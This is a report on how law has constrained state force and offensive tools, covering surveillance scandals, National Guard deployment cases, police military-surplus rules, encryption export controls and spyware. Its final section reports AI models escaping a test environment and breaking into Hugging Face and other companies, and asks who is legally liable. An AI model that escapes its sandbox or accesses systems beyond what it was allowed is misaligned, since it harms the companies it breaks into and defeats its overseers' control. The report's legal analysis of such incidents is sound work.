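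The public spending database was less reliable. It showed Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the agency that arrests and deports immigrants, spending $19.7 million on firearms, about eight times the agency's own figure. Much of the difference arose because the agency had listed itself as the funder when it bought guns for others. A member of Congress who used the database to judge which agency was arming too quickly could easily have blamed the wrong one.

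Civilian agencies can also put organised force on the streets. GAO's *Federal Tactical Teams* (2020) counted 25 specialised federal teams for tasks such as hostage rescue, and 16 of them reported deployments connected with the protests of May and June 2020. The Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to them, because they are not part of the armed forces.

### What secrecy did to the CIA clause

In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church began investigating the intelligence agencies, after newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. It found that the CIA had opened nearly 250,000 letters between 1953 and 1973. The agency had also built files on about 7,200 Americans and an index of some 300,000 names in Operation CHAOS, a programme aimed at the movement against the Vietnam War. A presidential commission concluded that parts of CHAOS were outside the CIA's legal authority.

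The CIA arrested no one, perhaps because the law denied it police powers, but it secretly read people's letters. The law also banned it from internal-security functions but provided no inspector to detect breaches. Other agencies had fewer restrictions. The Church Committee found that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had obtained millions of private telegrams from cable companies. The FBI had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files and had sent Martin Luther King Jr. an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

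Congress responded with permanent intelligence committees and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The Act requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps someone in the United States for foreign intelligence. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Unlike the CIA clause, the Act let an outsider refuse surveillance before it began.

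The requirement to get a court order for surveillance worked only when officials went to the court. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without such orders. The public learned of this in December 2005. In 2008 Congress changed the law to allow much of this kind of collection under court-approved procedures, and gave legal immunity to the telephone companies that had helped.

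### What budgets achieved

Congress can stop a military operation by refusing to pay for it. In 1973 it barred funds for American combat in Indochina after 15 August, and the bombing of Cambodia stopped that day. The operation was public, expensive and dependent on new money, so the president could not easily continue it another way.

The executive branch can fund smaller operations from other sources. In 1984 Congress forbade the intelligence agencies to spend money on the Contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. White House staff used foreign donations and the profits of secret arms sales to Iran to keep the Contras supplied.

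A lapse in funding can also fail to restrain an existing army. When Congress missed its funding deadline in October 2025, the Trump administration used about $8 billion in unspent research money to help pay the troops. Few members of Congress wanted soldiers to go unpaid, so this was not much of a confrontation. Still, the army did not immediately depend on the congressional vote that the framers had relied on to restrain it.

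### What courts achieved

In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, President Trump took command of about 4,000 California National Guard soldiers over Governor Gavin Newsom's objection. According to Fortune (2025), no president had deployed a state's Guard without its governor's permission since 1965. Instead of the Insurrection Act, Trump used a lesser-known law, section 12406, which applies during an invasion or a rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law.

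California sued, and District Judge Charles Breyer (2025) ruled within days that the call-up was unlawful, though he did not yet find a breach of the Posse Comitatus Act. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended his order and let the deployment continue. It said judges owed the president great deference on whether the legal conditions for the call-up existed.

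In September, after a trial, Breyer held that the administration had also violated the Posse Comitatus Act. Soldiers had set up security perimeters, blocked traffic, and controlled crowds, which he regarded as law enforcement. The Ninth Circuit paused that order too.

The U.S. Supreme Court settled more of the question in *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), a case from Chicago. Trump had called up 300 Illinois National Guard members on 4 October, and a judge blocked their deployment five days later. On 23 December, the Court left the block in place by six votes to three.

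The Court's reasoning depended on the Posse Comitatus Act, which normally forbids the military to execute the laws. The Court read "regular forces" in section 12406 as probably meaning the professional military. On that reading, a president can use the section only if the military is unable to execute the laws, a condition that makes sense only where the military could lawfully execute them. The government replied that the president has inherent power to protect federal staff and buildings. But it also maintained that such protection does not count as executing the laws, and if so, protection could hardly satisfy a statute about executing the laws.

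Justice Samuel Alito dissented, objecting that Illinois had never defended this reading of "regular forces" in the lower courts and that the majority had added a condition Congress did not write. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, worried that a mob might attack a courthouse when the military could not arrive in time. He also noted that the Court had not addressed the Insurrection Act, and that the ruling might lead presidents to use regular soldiers more often. Just Security, a legal publication, reports that scholars think Trump could still invoke the Insurrection Act or claim inherent power, though the Court's reasoning creates obstacles to both.

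In California, Breyer issued a new order against the call-up on 10 December, and the Ninth Circuit paused part of it. After the Supreme Court's ruling, the administration agreed to let that order stand while it appealed. Bloomberg Government's *National Guard Troops in LA to Return to Newsom’s Control* (2025) reported that on 31 December the Ninth Circuit allowed the California troops to return to Newsom's control. On 23 October 2026, the appeals panel that had first sided with Trump held 2–1 that the call-up was unlawful. Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that the majority also rejected the claim of a rebellion as outside any "range of honest judgment". The dissenting judge thought the court should not have ruled, because the government wanted to drop its appeal.

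The Ninth Circuit's decision on the California National Guard call-up binds later panels of that court, but it did not resolve whether the soldiers' conduct broke the Posse Comitatus Act. Guard troops remained in Washington, D.C., under a different law, according to UA.News' *US court rules Trump’s California National Guard deployment unlawful*. Somin (2026) sees little immediate effect but thinks the ruling matters because it confirms that judges can review such orders (*Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*).

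The courts stopped the Chicago deployment almost at once but took more than six months to return California's troops. The difference came mostly from what judges allowed during the appeals. Because judges deferred to the government, they also depended on its account of events. The Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026) reports that a ruling in favour of a similar deployment in Portland rested partly on data that the Justice Department later admitted was false. The administration did obey the orders that took effect.

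### What refusal achieved

A coup can succeed before a court can schedule a hearing. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly demands it, so Yoon's plan depended on preventing a vote.

Kwak Jong-geun, who commanded the army's special forces, testified that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break into the chamber and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak said he did not carry out the order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that he had received a similar order from his superior, and had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove lawmakers. About two and a half hours after the declaration, all 190 members who had reached the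 chamber voted to end martial law. Yoon complied before dawn, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

Forethought thinks the commanders' refusals probably prevented something worse. The timing supports this, since the vote could have failed if soldiers had cleared the chamber an hour earlier. But the commanders refused only some orders. Kwak had sent troops as ordered, some of whom broke windows to get in, and police had blocked the gates. The Assembly also gained time because lawmakers climbed over fences and staff barricaded the doors.

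Refusal can also work inside an office. In March 2004 James Comey, then acting US attorney general, refused to certify that part of Bush's secret surveillance programme was legal. He and the FBI director prepared to resign, and Bush agreed to changes, although the programme continued. Both Comey and the Korean officers could point to a law that made the order doubtful, but the law could work only if someone in the chain of command was willing to act on it. AI systems that replaced those people might not refuse.

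## What happened when governments restricted police equipment?

Limits on federal forces do not cover most American police officers, who work for cities, counties and states. The machine-gun ban also exempts their departments. The federal government influences what these departments own mainly by giving them equipment or helping them buy it, and presidents have repeatedly changed the terms since 2015.

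### The surplus programme

Congress first let the Pentagon pass unwanted equipment to police around 1990. The current law, *Excess personal property* in the U.S. Code, dates from 1996, and people still call it the 1033 programme after the section of the defence act that created it. Police get the equipment free, but they take it as is and pay all costs after the transfer. The clause that authorises transfers names only federal and state agencies, but the Pentagon reads it as covering local and tribal police too.

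The Defense Logistics Agency's *LESO Public Information*, a page from the office that runs the programme, reports that everything transferred so far originally cost more than $8.4 billion. More than 8,800 agencies have enrolled. They mostly receive ordinary items such as clothing, tools and office supplies. Small arms make up less than 2 percent of transfers and tactical vehicles less than 1 percent.

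Ordinary items become the police department's property. The Pentagon has traditionally lent rifles, armoured vehicles and other "controlled" items, so departments had to account for them and return them when they no longer needed them or when the Pentagon asked for them back.

Few people outside policing knew about the programme until August 2014, when officers with military-style rifles confronted protesters from the tops of armoured vehicles in Ferguson, Missouri. President Barack Obama ordered a review that month.

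### Four changes of direction

Obama's *Executive Order 13688* (2015) set up the Law Enforcement Equipment Working Group, made up of senior officials, to recommend which equipment the government should stop supplying. The order itself did not ban anything. The group's *Recommendations Pursuant to Executive Order 13688* (May 2015) proposed two lists.

The prohibited list included tracked armoured vehicles, armed aircraft, grenade launchers, bayonets and guns of .50 calibre or more. Police could still get items on the controlled list, such as drones and wheeled armoured vehicles, if they explained why they needed them and showed that their civilian governing body had agreed. Forces that served only schools could not get controlled items at all. Education Week (2017) found that school police in at least 22 states had used the programme before these rules.

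The group worried that military-looking equipment would damage public trust and encourage tactics unsuited to policing. It also thought police could do without the prohibited items. Other devices can launch tear gas, for example, and police can use a utility knife for the legitimate purposes of a bayonet.

However, the lists applied only to equipment that came from the federal government or that police bought with federal money. According to the report, departments could still buy anything on the lists with other funds. The policy therefore did not make it illegal for police to have the equipment.

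It also changed less than the prohibited list suggests, because the Pentagon already refused to transfer most of the items. The Defense Logistics Agency had supplied only three of the listed types, and it recalled all three. By April 2016 police had returned 126 tracked vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets.

President Donald Trump reversed the policy in August 2017. The White House's *Executive Order 13809* (2017) revoked Obama's order and required agencies to stop applying the recommendations immediately. Tracked vehicles and bayonets became available again, and school police regained access. Grenade launchers remained unavailable because the Pentagon had independently stopped issuing them in 1999.

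President Joe Biden restored and extended the limits in May 2022. The White House's *EO 14074* required five agency heads to prohibit a longer list of equipment as far as existing law allowed. The list added silencers and any weapon covered by the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Police departments also had to agree to return controlled equipment if the Justice Department or a court found a pattern of civil rights violations. The immediate effect was again small. The Pentagon recalled and destroyed 240 silencers.

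Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked 78 measures in all, including Biden's main order on artificial intelligence. Sixteen days later the Defense Logistics Agency made silencers available again and dropped the special conditions on armoured vehicles and on long-range acoustic devices, which can emit painfully loud sound.

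Congress has written some limits on police access to surplus equipment into statute. Since late 2015, departments have had to certify every year, with their governing body's authorisation, that they have published rules for using controlled equipment. In January 2021 Congress also barred the Pentagon from giving state, local and tribal police bayonets, most grenades, armed tracked vehicles or armed drones, though the ban does not cover federal agencies. The National Association of Police Organizations therefore overstated the position when it told its members, in *President Trump Signs EOs Supporting Public Safety* (2025), that local police once again had "unfettered access" to surplus equipment.

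The table shows what the Pentagon could supply to local police at each stage.

| Equipment | 2015 order | After August 2017 | 2022 order | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayonets | Barred | Available until Congress barred them in 2021 | Barred | Barred by statute |
| Armed drones | Barred | Barred by Pentagon policy, then by statute | Barred | Barred by statute |
| Grenade launchers | Barred | Not issued, by Pentagon policy | Barred | Not issued, by Pentagon policy |
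| Unarmed tracked armoured vehicles | Barred | Available | Only for listed purposes, such as rescues | Available |
| Silencers | Not barred | Not barred | Barred | Available |

Obama's prohibited list lasted about 27 months and Biden's order about 32. Restricting equipment was slower than releasing it, since both presidents had to rely on agencies to work out the details, while Trump only had to cancel the restrictions. A statute is harder to undo, but the one in which Congress banned bayonets may have survived partly because it affected police so little. Only five departments still had bayonets at the time, 63 in total, and the statute left the president free to decide about unarmed armoured vehicles, which police want much more.

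### When a loan becomes a gift

Some effects of an executive order remain after it is revoked. Trump could let police have silencers again, but the Pentagon had already destroyed 240 of theirs. The effects of loosening rules can also be hard to reverse.

In April 2025, Trump signed *Executive Order 14288* (White House, 2025), which required officials to increase the supply of surplus military equipment to local police within 90 days. Joy (2026) reports in *Removing roadblocks*, an article in the Defense Logistics Agency's magazine, that police requests now take priority over those of other special programmes, such as the one for firefighters. The agency has also since begun to transfer ownership of small arms. In March 2026, a Michigan sheriff's office became the first local force to gain ownership, of two guns, and a Michigan police department gained ownership of 17 more in April.

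Departments around the country have about 40,000 of these guns on loan. Under Biden's order, the Defense Logistics Agency's *Controlled Property* said the Pentagon would keep ownership of listed equipment "in perpetuity". A department that owns its guns no longer has to file reports on damage or modifications, which saves a lot of paperwork. But a future president could not recall those guns the way Obama recalled the grenade launchers, because the federal government would no longer own them.

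Police can also buy equipment at federal prices through the less familiar 1122 programme. The Intercept's *An Obscure Military Program Helps Local Cops Buy Armored Cars and Spyware* (2025) covers research by Women for Weapons Trade Transparency, a campaign group that wants to abolish the programme. The group traced $127 million of purchases, including 16 BearCat armoured vehicles and a $1.5 million surveillance software licence for the Texas state police. Much of the rest was routine equipment such as patrol cars and radios. The group's co-founder, Lillian Mauldin, guesses that the true total exceeds $500 million, but the Army has not published central records that would confirm or refute this.

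Even the free programme had weak checks on who was applying. In 2017 GAO, Congress's auditor, invented a federal police agency, applied in its name and received more than 100 controlled items worth about $1.2 million, including night-vision goggles. The Pentagon had carefully defined what equipment it would transfer but did not check that the agency existed. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, cites GAO's test as evidence of poor oversight.

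### Did the equipment reduce crime?

The effects of military equipment are hard to measure because police may ask for more of it when crime is rising, which could make useful equipment look harmful in a simple comparison. Two economic studies from 2017 tried to avoid this problem by finding reasons for transfers that were unrelated to local crime.

*Police Officer on the Frontline or a Soldier?* (Bove and Gavrilova, 2017) estimated that a 10 percent increase in aid reduced crime by 5.9 offences per 100,000 people. The estimate relies on changes in national military spending between 2006 and 2012. These changes affect how much surplus is available, and counties that regularly use the programme should gain or lose the most. The method works only if military spending does not affect crime in those counties in some other way.

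Harris, Park, Bruce and colleagues (2017), in *Peacekeeping Force*, estimated the effects of tactical equipment partly from how far police departments were from the centres that hand out surplus, since departments pay to collect it. They found that the equipment reduced some crime, assaults on officers and citizen complaints, and did not find an increase in deaths caused by police.

Attorney General Jeff Sessions soon cited these results. In August 2017, he told a police union that Trump was reversing the restrictions and said studies had shown that the equipment reduced crime, assaults on officers and complaints.

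Two papers in 2021 gave strong reasons to doubt that military equipment helped local police reduce crime. *Counterevidence of Crime-Reduction Effects from Federal Grants of Military Equipment to Local Police* (Gunderson, Cohen, Schiff and colleagues, 2021) repeated the earlier analyses with newer records that named the departments receiving equipment. The older data had grouped transfers by county, so a sheriff's armoured vehicle could be linked to crime in a city it never entered. With the better records, the paper found no reliable evidence that the equipment reduced crime.

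Lowande (2021), in *Police Demilitarization and Violent Crime*, assembled 3.8 million archived inventory records and found that earlier studies had missed most of the variation in what police held. He then compared several hundred departments that had to give up equipment under Obama's recall with departments that kept similar items, using records from before and after the recall. The recall had little or no detectable effect on violent crime or officers' safety.

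This is a better design, because the government chose the items by type rather than by how much crime a department faced. But most of the returned items were bayonets, and nobody would expect their loss to affect the murder rate. A department that lost a tracked vehicle could still apply for a wheeled one. Lowande's result is therefore good evidence that the 2015 recall was safe, but weaker evidence about the effect of removing all armoured vehicles from police.

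Much of the disagreement comes from the records. The Pentagon's inventory tracks government property, so it shows what departments hold on a given day. Ordinary items leave the inventory once the police own them, and a vehicle that a department received in 2008 and returned in 2011 would not appear in a 2014 list. The Defense Logistics Agency began posting the current data only in financial year 2017. In June 2012 the Pentagon stopped transfers and told coordinators in 49 states to certify where their equipment was, according to Police Magazine's *Pentagon Halts Military Surplus Equipment To Police* (2012).

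*Militarization and Police Violence* (Delehanty, Mewhirter, Welch and colleagues, 2017), which critics of the programme cite, has the same weakness because it also relied on the early county data. It studied counties in four states and estimated that police killed more than twice as many people where transfers were highest as where there were none.

To judge any possession rule, researchers need to know who had the item before and after the rule, and what people obtained instead. If a study finds that a ban had no effect, the equipment may have been useless or police may have bought the same thing elsewhere, and researchers cannot tell which from the federal inventory. A government that wants to learn whether its rule works would have to start keeping proper records before the rule takes effect. Transferring ownership of guns to police will make this harder because those guns will drop out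 of the reports.

Equipment is also only part of what people mean by militarised policing. In *Militarization Fails to Enhance Police Safety or Reduce Crime but May Harm Police Reputation*, Mummolo (2018) examined about 8,200 deployments of SWAT teams, the heavily armed units that police use for dangerous operations. The deployments took place from 2010 to 2014 in Maryland, which had required its police to report every one. Roughly nine in ten were to serve search warrants. Areas with more Black residents had more deployments, even after he accounted for crime rates.

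He then followed about 9,000 police agencies nationwide from 2000 to 2008. Creating a SWAT team did not measurably reduce crime or make officers safer. In survey experiments, people who saw pictures of heavily armed police were less willing to support police funding than people who saw officers in ordinary uniform. A department can form a SWAT team with rifles it bought itself, so limits on federal surplus equipment would not necessarily change these results.

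### California's public vote

California took a different approach in a 2021 law, AB 481. It leaves the decision to the elected body that oversees each police force, usually a city council or county board of supervisors, which must decide in public. The law applies however the police get the equipment, so they cannot avoid the vote by buying it with local money or borrowing it from a neighbouring force.

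The list covers drones and ground robots, armoured vehicles, .50-calibre guns, tear gas, acoustic devices and launchers for bean-bag rounds. It also covers many rifles, but exempts standard-issue service weapons. Before acquiring anything on the list, the police must write a policy that describes the equipment, its cost and its permitted uses, and publish it at least 30 days before a public hearing. The governing body can approve the policy only if it finds that the policy protects people's rights and that no reasonable alternative to the equipment would keep officers and civilians as safe.

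Police also needed approval for equipment they already had. They had to start seeking it by May 2022, and if the governing body did not approve their proposed policy within 180 days of receiving it, they had to stop using the equipment. Every year, police must also report how they used the equipment, what it cost and what complaints they received, and the governing body must decide whether to renew its approval.

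AB 481 does not prohibit any equipment. A council that trusts its police chief can approve everything, and few council members know enough about armoured vehicles to challenge an expert who says there is no alternative. But the law does force the police to publish their plans in writing, as happened in San Francisco within a year.

### Robots and drones that can use force

The background to San Francisco's dispute was the first known case of American police using a robot to kill someone, in Dallas in 2016. On 7 July a gunman, Micah Johnson, shot dead five police officers during a protest and then retreated into a college building. After hours of negotiation, police attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him and detonated the explosive, killing him. A grand jury later declined to charge the officers.

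Dallas police improvised an armed robot in an emergency by combining an unarmed robot with explosives they already had. A bomb squad has good reason to keep both. A ban on possessing armed robots would not have prevented this unless it also covered improvised ones. A rule on use fits the case better, because it could let police keep the robot for bomb disposal but forbid them to use it against people.

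In 2022, AB 481 required San Francisco's police to submit a policy for their existing equipment, including 17 robots. Supervisor Aaron Peskin added a sentence forbidding the use of robots as force against any person, but the police struck it out. Their version let them use robots to kill when lives were in imminent danger and no other option was as good. They said they had no plans to fit the robots with guns, but might send one in with explosives.

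On 29 November the Board of Supervisors approved the policy by eight votes to three, after adding a requirement that a senior officer authorise any such use. The decision drew protests and international attention. A week later the board reversed itself, banning lethal force by robots for the time being and sending the question back to a committee.

The police kept all their robots throughout. The public vote drew attention to one sentence in a long equipment policy, and political pressure got it changed. The outcome could have been different in a city with different voters, or after an attack like the one in Dallas.

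Separate federal rules now limit how police can arm drones and robots, but they leave gaps. Trump's revocation in January 2025 removed the clause on autonomous weapons from the rules on surplus military equipment. Congress's ban on transferring armed drones still applies, but it covers only what the Pentagon gives away and does not mention armed ground robots without tracks. A 2018 aviation law also forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration permits it. Some states have their own rules. North Dakota, for instance, banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, but not less harmful ones.

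In December 2025 Congress allowed state and local police to disable or seize drones that threaten places such as stadiums. Previously only a few federal departments could do this. Officers must have completed federal training and must use equipment from an approved federal list, so the law in effect licenses the capability to a large new group.

In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, proposed drones that could stun a school attacker, and nine of the twelve members of its ethics board resigned in protest. Axon paused the project. In 2025 Florida funded a trial by another company, Campus Guardian Angel, which keeps drones inside schools. If an attack begins, its remote pilots can fly them into the gunman or fire pepper rounds at him. The pilots work for the company, so a law like AB 481, which covers only law enforcement agencies, might not apply to them.

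## Has law managed to control offensive software?

Software is harder to take back than the armoured vehicles that President Obama recalled from the police, because a department that returns software may still have a copy. Governments have tried to control several kinds of software anyway. Their longest attempt concerned encryption, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them.

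### Encryption as a munition

Encryption protects computers rather than attacking them, but it also stops spies from reading foreign messages. One official justification for controlling it was that it has military applications, according to *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations* (Hecker, 1999). Until December 1996, the US government listed it as a munition, like tanks and warplanes.

According to a 1996 National Research Council report, every export of encryption from the United States needed a specific decision by the State Department, which could take a long time. Imports were unrestricted, and Americans could use any encryption they liked at home, so the rules limited only what foreigners could have. The rules covered software and technical information as well as machines. According to MIT CSAIL's *Export controls*, even posting encryption software on the internet where people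 abroad could get it was illegal.

Companies could get export approval more easily for weak encryption, and from 1992 officials generally approved programs with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. Netscape, which made an early web browser, therefore offered a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break a message from the foreign version in eight days.

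Strong encryption reached other countries anyway. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared overseas. Federal authorities investigated for about three years whether he had exported a munition, then closed the case without charges. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published the program's code as a book. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

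The Clinton administration loosened the rules in stages. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain keys. It retreated from that condition in 1998, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001). Under rules issued in January 2000, companies could export encryption of any strength to most users after a technical review, except in countries the US government linked to terrorism. Publishers of open-source software only had to notify the government. Sellers of commercial products still faced reviews, and eWeek's *Crypto Headache* reported that some were complaining about them 15 months later.

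Commercial pressure was probably the main reason the United States loosened its export controls on encryption. An industry-sponsored study in 1999 counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries, so foreign customers who could not buy strong encryption from American companies could buy it elsewhere. Online shopping also needed protection that 40-bit and 56-bit keys no longer gave. In 1998 a campaign group spent less than $250,000 to build a machine that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. Courts had also begun to treat computer code as protected speech.

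The controls did have an effect, because most people use whatever encryption comes with their software and never look for something like PGP. The controls may have let American spies easily read people's communications for several more years. They also did lasting damage, because developers never removed the old export-grade encryption. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force many browsers and websites to use it.

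Rules on encryption are an imperfect precedent for rules on hacking tools. Everyone who banks online needs encryption, so a large industry had a reason to fight the rules. Far fewer people have a legitimate use for software that breaks into computers.

### The 2013 controls on intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about 40 countries to control exports of the same weapons and dual-use goods, though each government makes its own licensing decisions. In December 2013 its members added "intrusion software" to their lists, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

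To meet the definition, software had to be designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. It also had to take or change data, or divert a program from its normal path so that it ran instructions from outside. The members controlled the products used to create, deliver, operate or communicate with such software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because anyone who crossed a border with an infected phone could then have counted as an exporter.

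Security researchers objected most strongly to the control on technology. A researcher who finds a flaw often proves it is real by writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. Explaining the exploit to the foreign company that must fix the flaw could count as exporting technology for intrusion software.

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed to require licences for exports of offensive software and related technology to every country except Canada. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, under what is called the deemed export rule, so a researcher might have needed a licence to discuss such technology with a foreign colleague in the same office. Google warned that it could need tens of thousands of licences. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal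 complications. The department abandoned the proposal after receiving more than 260 public comments, most of them critical.

The Wassenaar members narrowed the text in 2017. The technology control no longer applies when people share information to get a flaw fixed or to respond to an attack. The product control now covers "command and control" of intrusion software instead of any operation of it or communication with it. The United States did not apply the controls until March 2022. It included an exception that lets companies export to most customers without a licence, but the exception excludes many government buyers in countries the United States distrusts. The American version therefore depends much more on who receives the software and why.

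It is hard to show that the controls reduced abuse. Hacking Team, an Italian company, was one of the sellers that prompted the controls. Italy gave it a broad export licence in 2015 and withdrew the licence only in 2016, after leaked internal emails showed that its customers included Sudan. The controls already covered Hacking Team's products, but Italian officials had approved the sales.

### Laws against hacking tools

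Export controls don't stop people from having a tool in their own country. Some criminal laws go further, and they use tests of purpose or intent to avoid punishing defenders.

Since 1968, section 2512 of the US federal criminal code has forbidden people to make, sell, advertise or possess a device if they know, or have reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. The penalty is up to five years in prison. One example in the Senate's report on the bill was a transmitter hidden in a martini olive. An ordinary tape recorder stays legal because secret listening is not its main use. Telephone companies, government bodies and their contractors are exempt when they act in the normal course of their work.

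Section 2512 also covers software. In 2014 the seller of StealthGenie, an app that secretly monitored calls and messages on another person's phone, pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine. The company had planned to market the app to people who suspected their partners of cheating, which made it hard to claim that its main use was something else.

Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires countries to criminalise making, selling, obtaining or possessing a program designed or adapted "primarily" for hacking offences, but only if the accused intends someone to use it for such an offence. The article creates no liability for authorised testing or protection of a computer system. Countries can opt out of most of the article, and the United States did so for tools whose main purpose is to damage data or disrupt systems.

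Germany applied the treaty through section 202c of its criminal code, which took effect in 2007. It punishes anyone who prepares a data-spying offence by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit one. The text has no explicit exception for defenders, and some researchers took their tools offline or moved them to foreign websites. A technology magazine tested the law by reporting Germany's cyber security agency to prosecutors for linking to a password-cracking program on its website. The prosecutors declined to pursue the case.

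In 2009 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected complaints from people who feared prosecution, including a university lecturer and a security company's manager. It held that a program does not fall under section 202c merely because criminals could use it, or even because it is well suited to crime. The author must have written or changed it for crime, and that purpose must be outwardly visible, for example in its design or marketing. A tester who obtains real malware to check a client's network also falls outside the section, because he is not preparing an offence.

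These tests protect defenders, but they require prosecutors to prove intent, which gun possession rules mostly avoid. A German prosecutor who finds a hacking program on someone's laptop has to prove what the program's author wrote it for and what the laptop's owner was preparing to do. StealthGenie was an easy case because its seller had put its purpose in writing.

### Spyware for governments only

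Spyware companies often say they keep their tools out of dangerous hands by selling only to governments. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner touching anything. According to Engadget's *Judge finds spyware-maker NSO Group liable for attacks on WhatsApp users*, NSO says that it supplies licensed intelligence and police agencies and that they choose the targets. Israel's defence ministry licenses NSO's exports.

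Governments have committed many of the abuses of offensive software. Researchers have found Pegasus on the phones of activists and journalists. According to KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026), Britain's NCSC estimates that some 100 countries have access to spyware and similar tools. A rule that lets any government buy these tools does not stop governments from spying on their critics.

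In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send NSO American technology, which officials will refuse by default, according to Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021). The listing does not stop NSO from having Pegasus or selling it. NSO was still on the list in June 2026, according to Meta's *Fighting Spyware* (2026). KUNR reports that NSO has been lobbying the Trump administration and has made an ally of the president its chairman, which suggests that the listing is probably hurting the company.

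President Biden's Executive Order 14093, from March 2023, bars US agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. Agencies can still use other commercial spyware or write their own.

In 2024, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) signed a $2 million contract with Paragon Solutions, whose Graphite software can break into phones remotely. The Biden administration paused the contract to check whether it complied with the order, and the Trump administration revived it in August 2025. The contract closed on 20 January 2026, and in May the Department of Homeland Security said that ICE had no relationship with Paragon or its new owner, according to NPR's *DHS says ICE has 'no relationship' with spyware maker Paragon Solutions* (2026).

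However, ICE has not given up spyware. On 1 April 2026 its acting director, Todd Lyons, told members of Congress that he had approved a commercial tool for investigating terrorist groups and fentanyl traffickers. He said he had certified that the tool complied with Biden's order, but he did not name it. The department would not tell NPR whether agents still had access to Paragon's tools, for example through another company. In July Senator Gary Peters asked ICE to explain its purchase, as CBS News reported in *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware* (2026). The order remains in force, but outsiders cannot tell whether ICE is following it, because the agency certifies its own compliance and keeps the product secret.

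Private lawsuits have produced the most detailed restrictions. In 2019 NSO used WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, to install Pegasus on about 1,400 devices. WhatsApp sued, and in December 2024 Judge Phyllis Hamilton found that NSO had broken federal and California hacking laws. A jury awarded $167.3 million in punitive damages, which Hamilton cut to about $4 million in October 2025 (Rijo, 2026, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*). She also issued a permanent injunction that bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts or developing technology that interacts with the service. The injunction also orders NSO to destroy any code that depends on WhatsApp, which is in effect a possession rule for one company.

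WhatsApp soon had trouble enforcing the injunction. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that NSO had sent people malicious links and created 23 new accounts. Its evidence was a declaration by one Meta investigator, who said the accounts had technical signatures that Meta associated with NSO but did not describe those signatures. On 16 October Hamilton refused because WhatsApp had not supplied "clear and convincing evidence", but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction. WhatsApp feared that revealing its methods would help spyware companies avoid detection (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Apple had dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. NSO is appealing against the injunction.

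### Hacking law and AI agents

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the 1986 law that NSO broke, mainly punishes unauthorised access to computers and has no general ban on possessing hacking tools. A security tester and a criminal can run the same exploit against the same machine, and the difference is that the machine's owner hired the tester. An inspector who found the exploit on either one's laptop could not tell whether that person had permission to use it.

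The CFAA also requires intent, which is hard to prove when an AI agent breaks in without being told to. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed similar break-ins during tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026).

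A human who did what OpenAI's models did would almost certainly face charges. But prosecutors must show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, who used to run a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, would not bring a Computer Fraud and Abuse Act charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, disagrees about later incidents, because he thinks only the first company could claim that it did not know its models might do this.

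Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests another route, section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the Act, which covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation and recklessly cause damage as a result. A company that switches off safeguards but leaves a network connection open might look reckless, but prosecutors would still have to attribute the break-in to a person or company that intended it.

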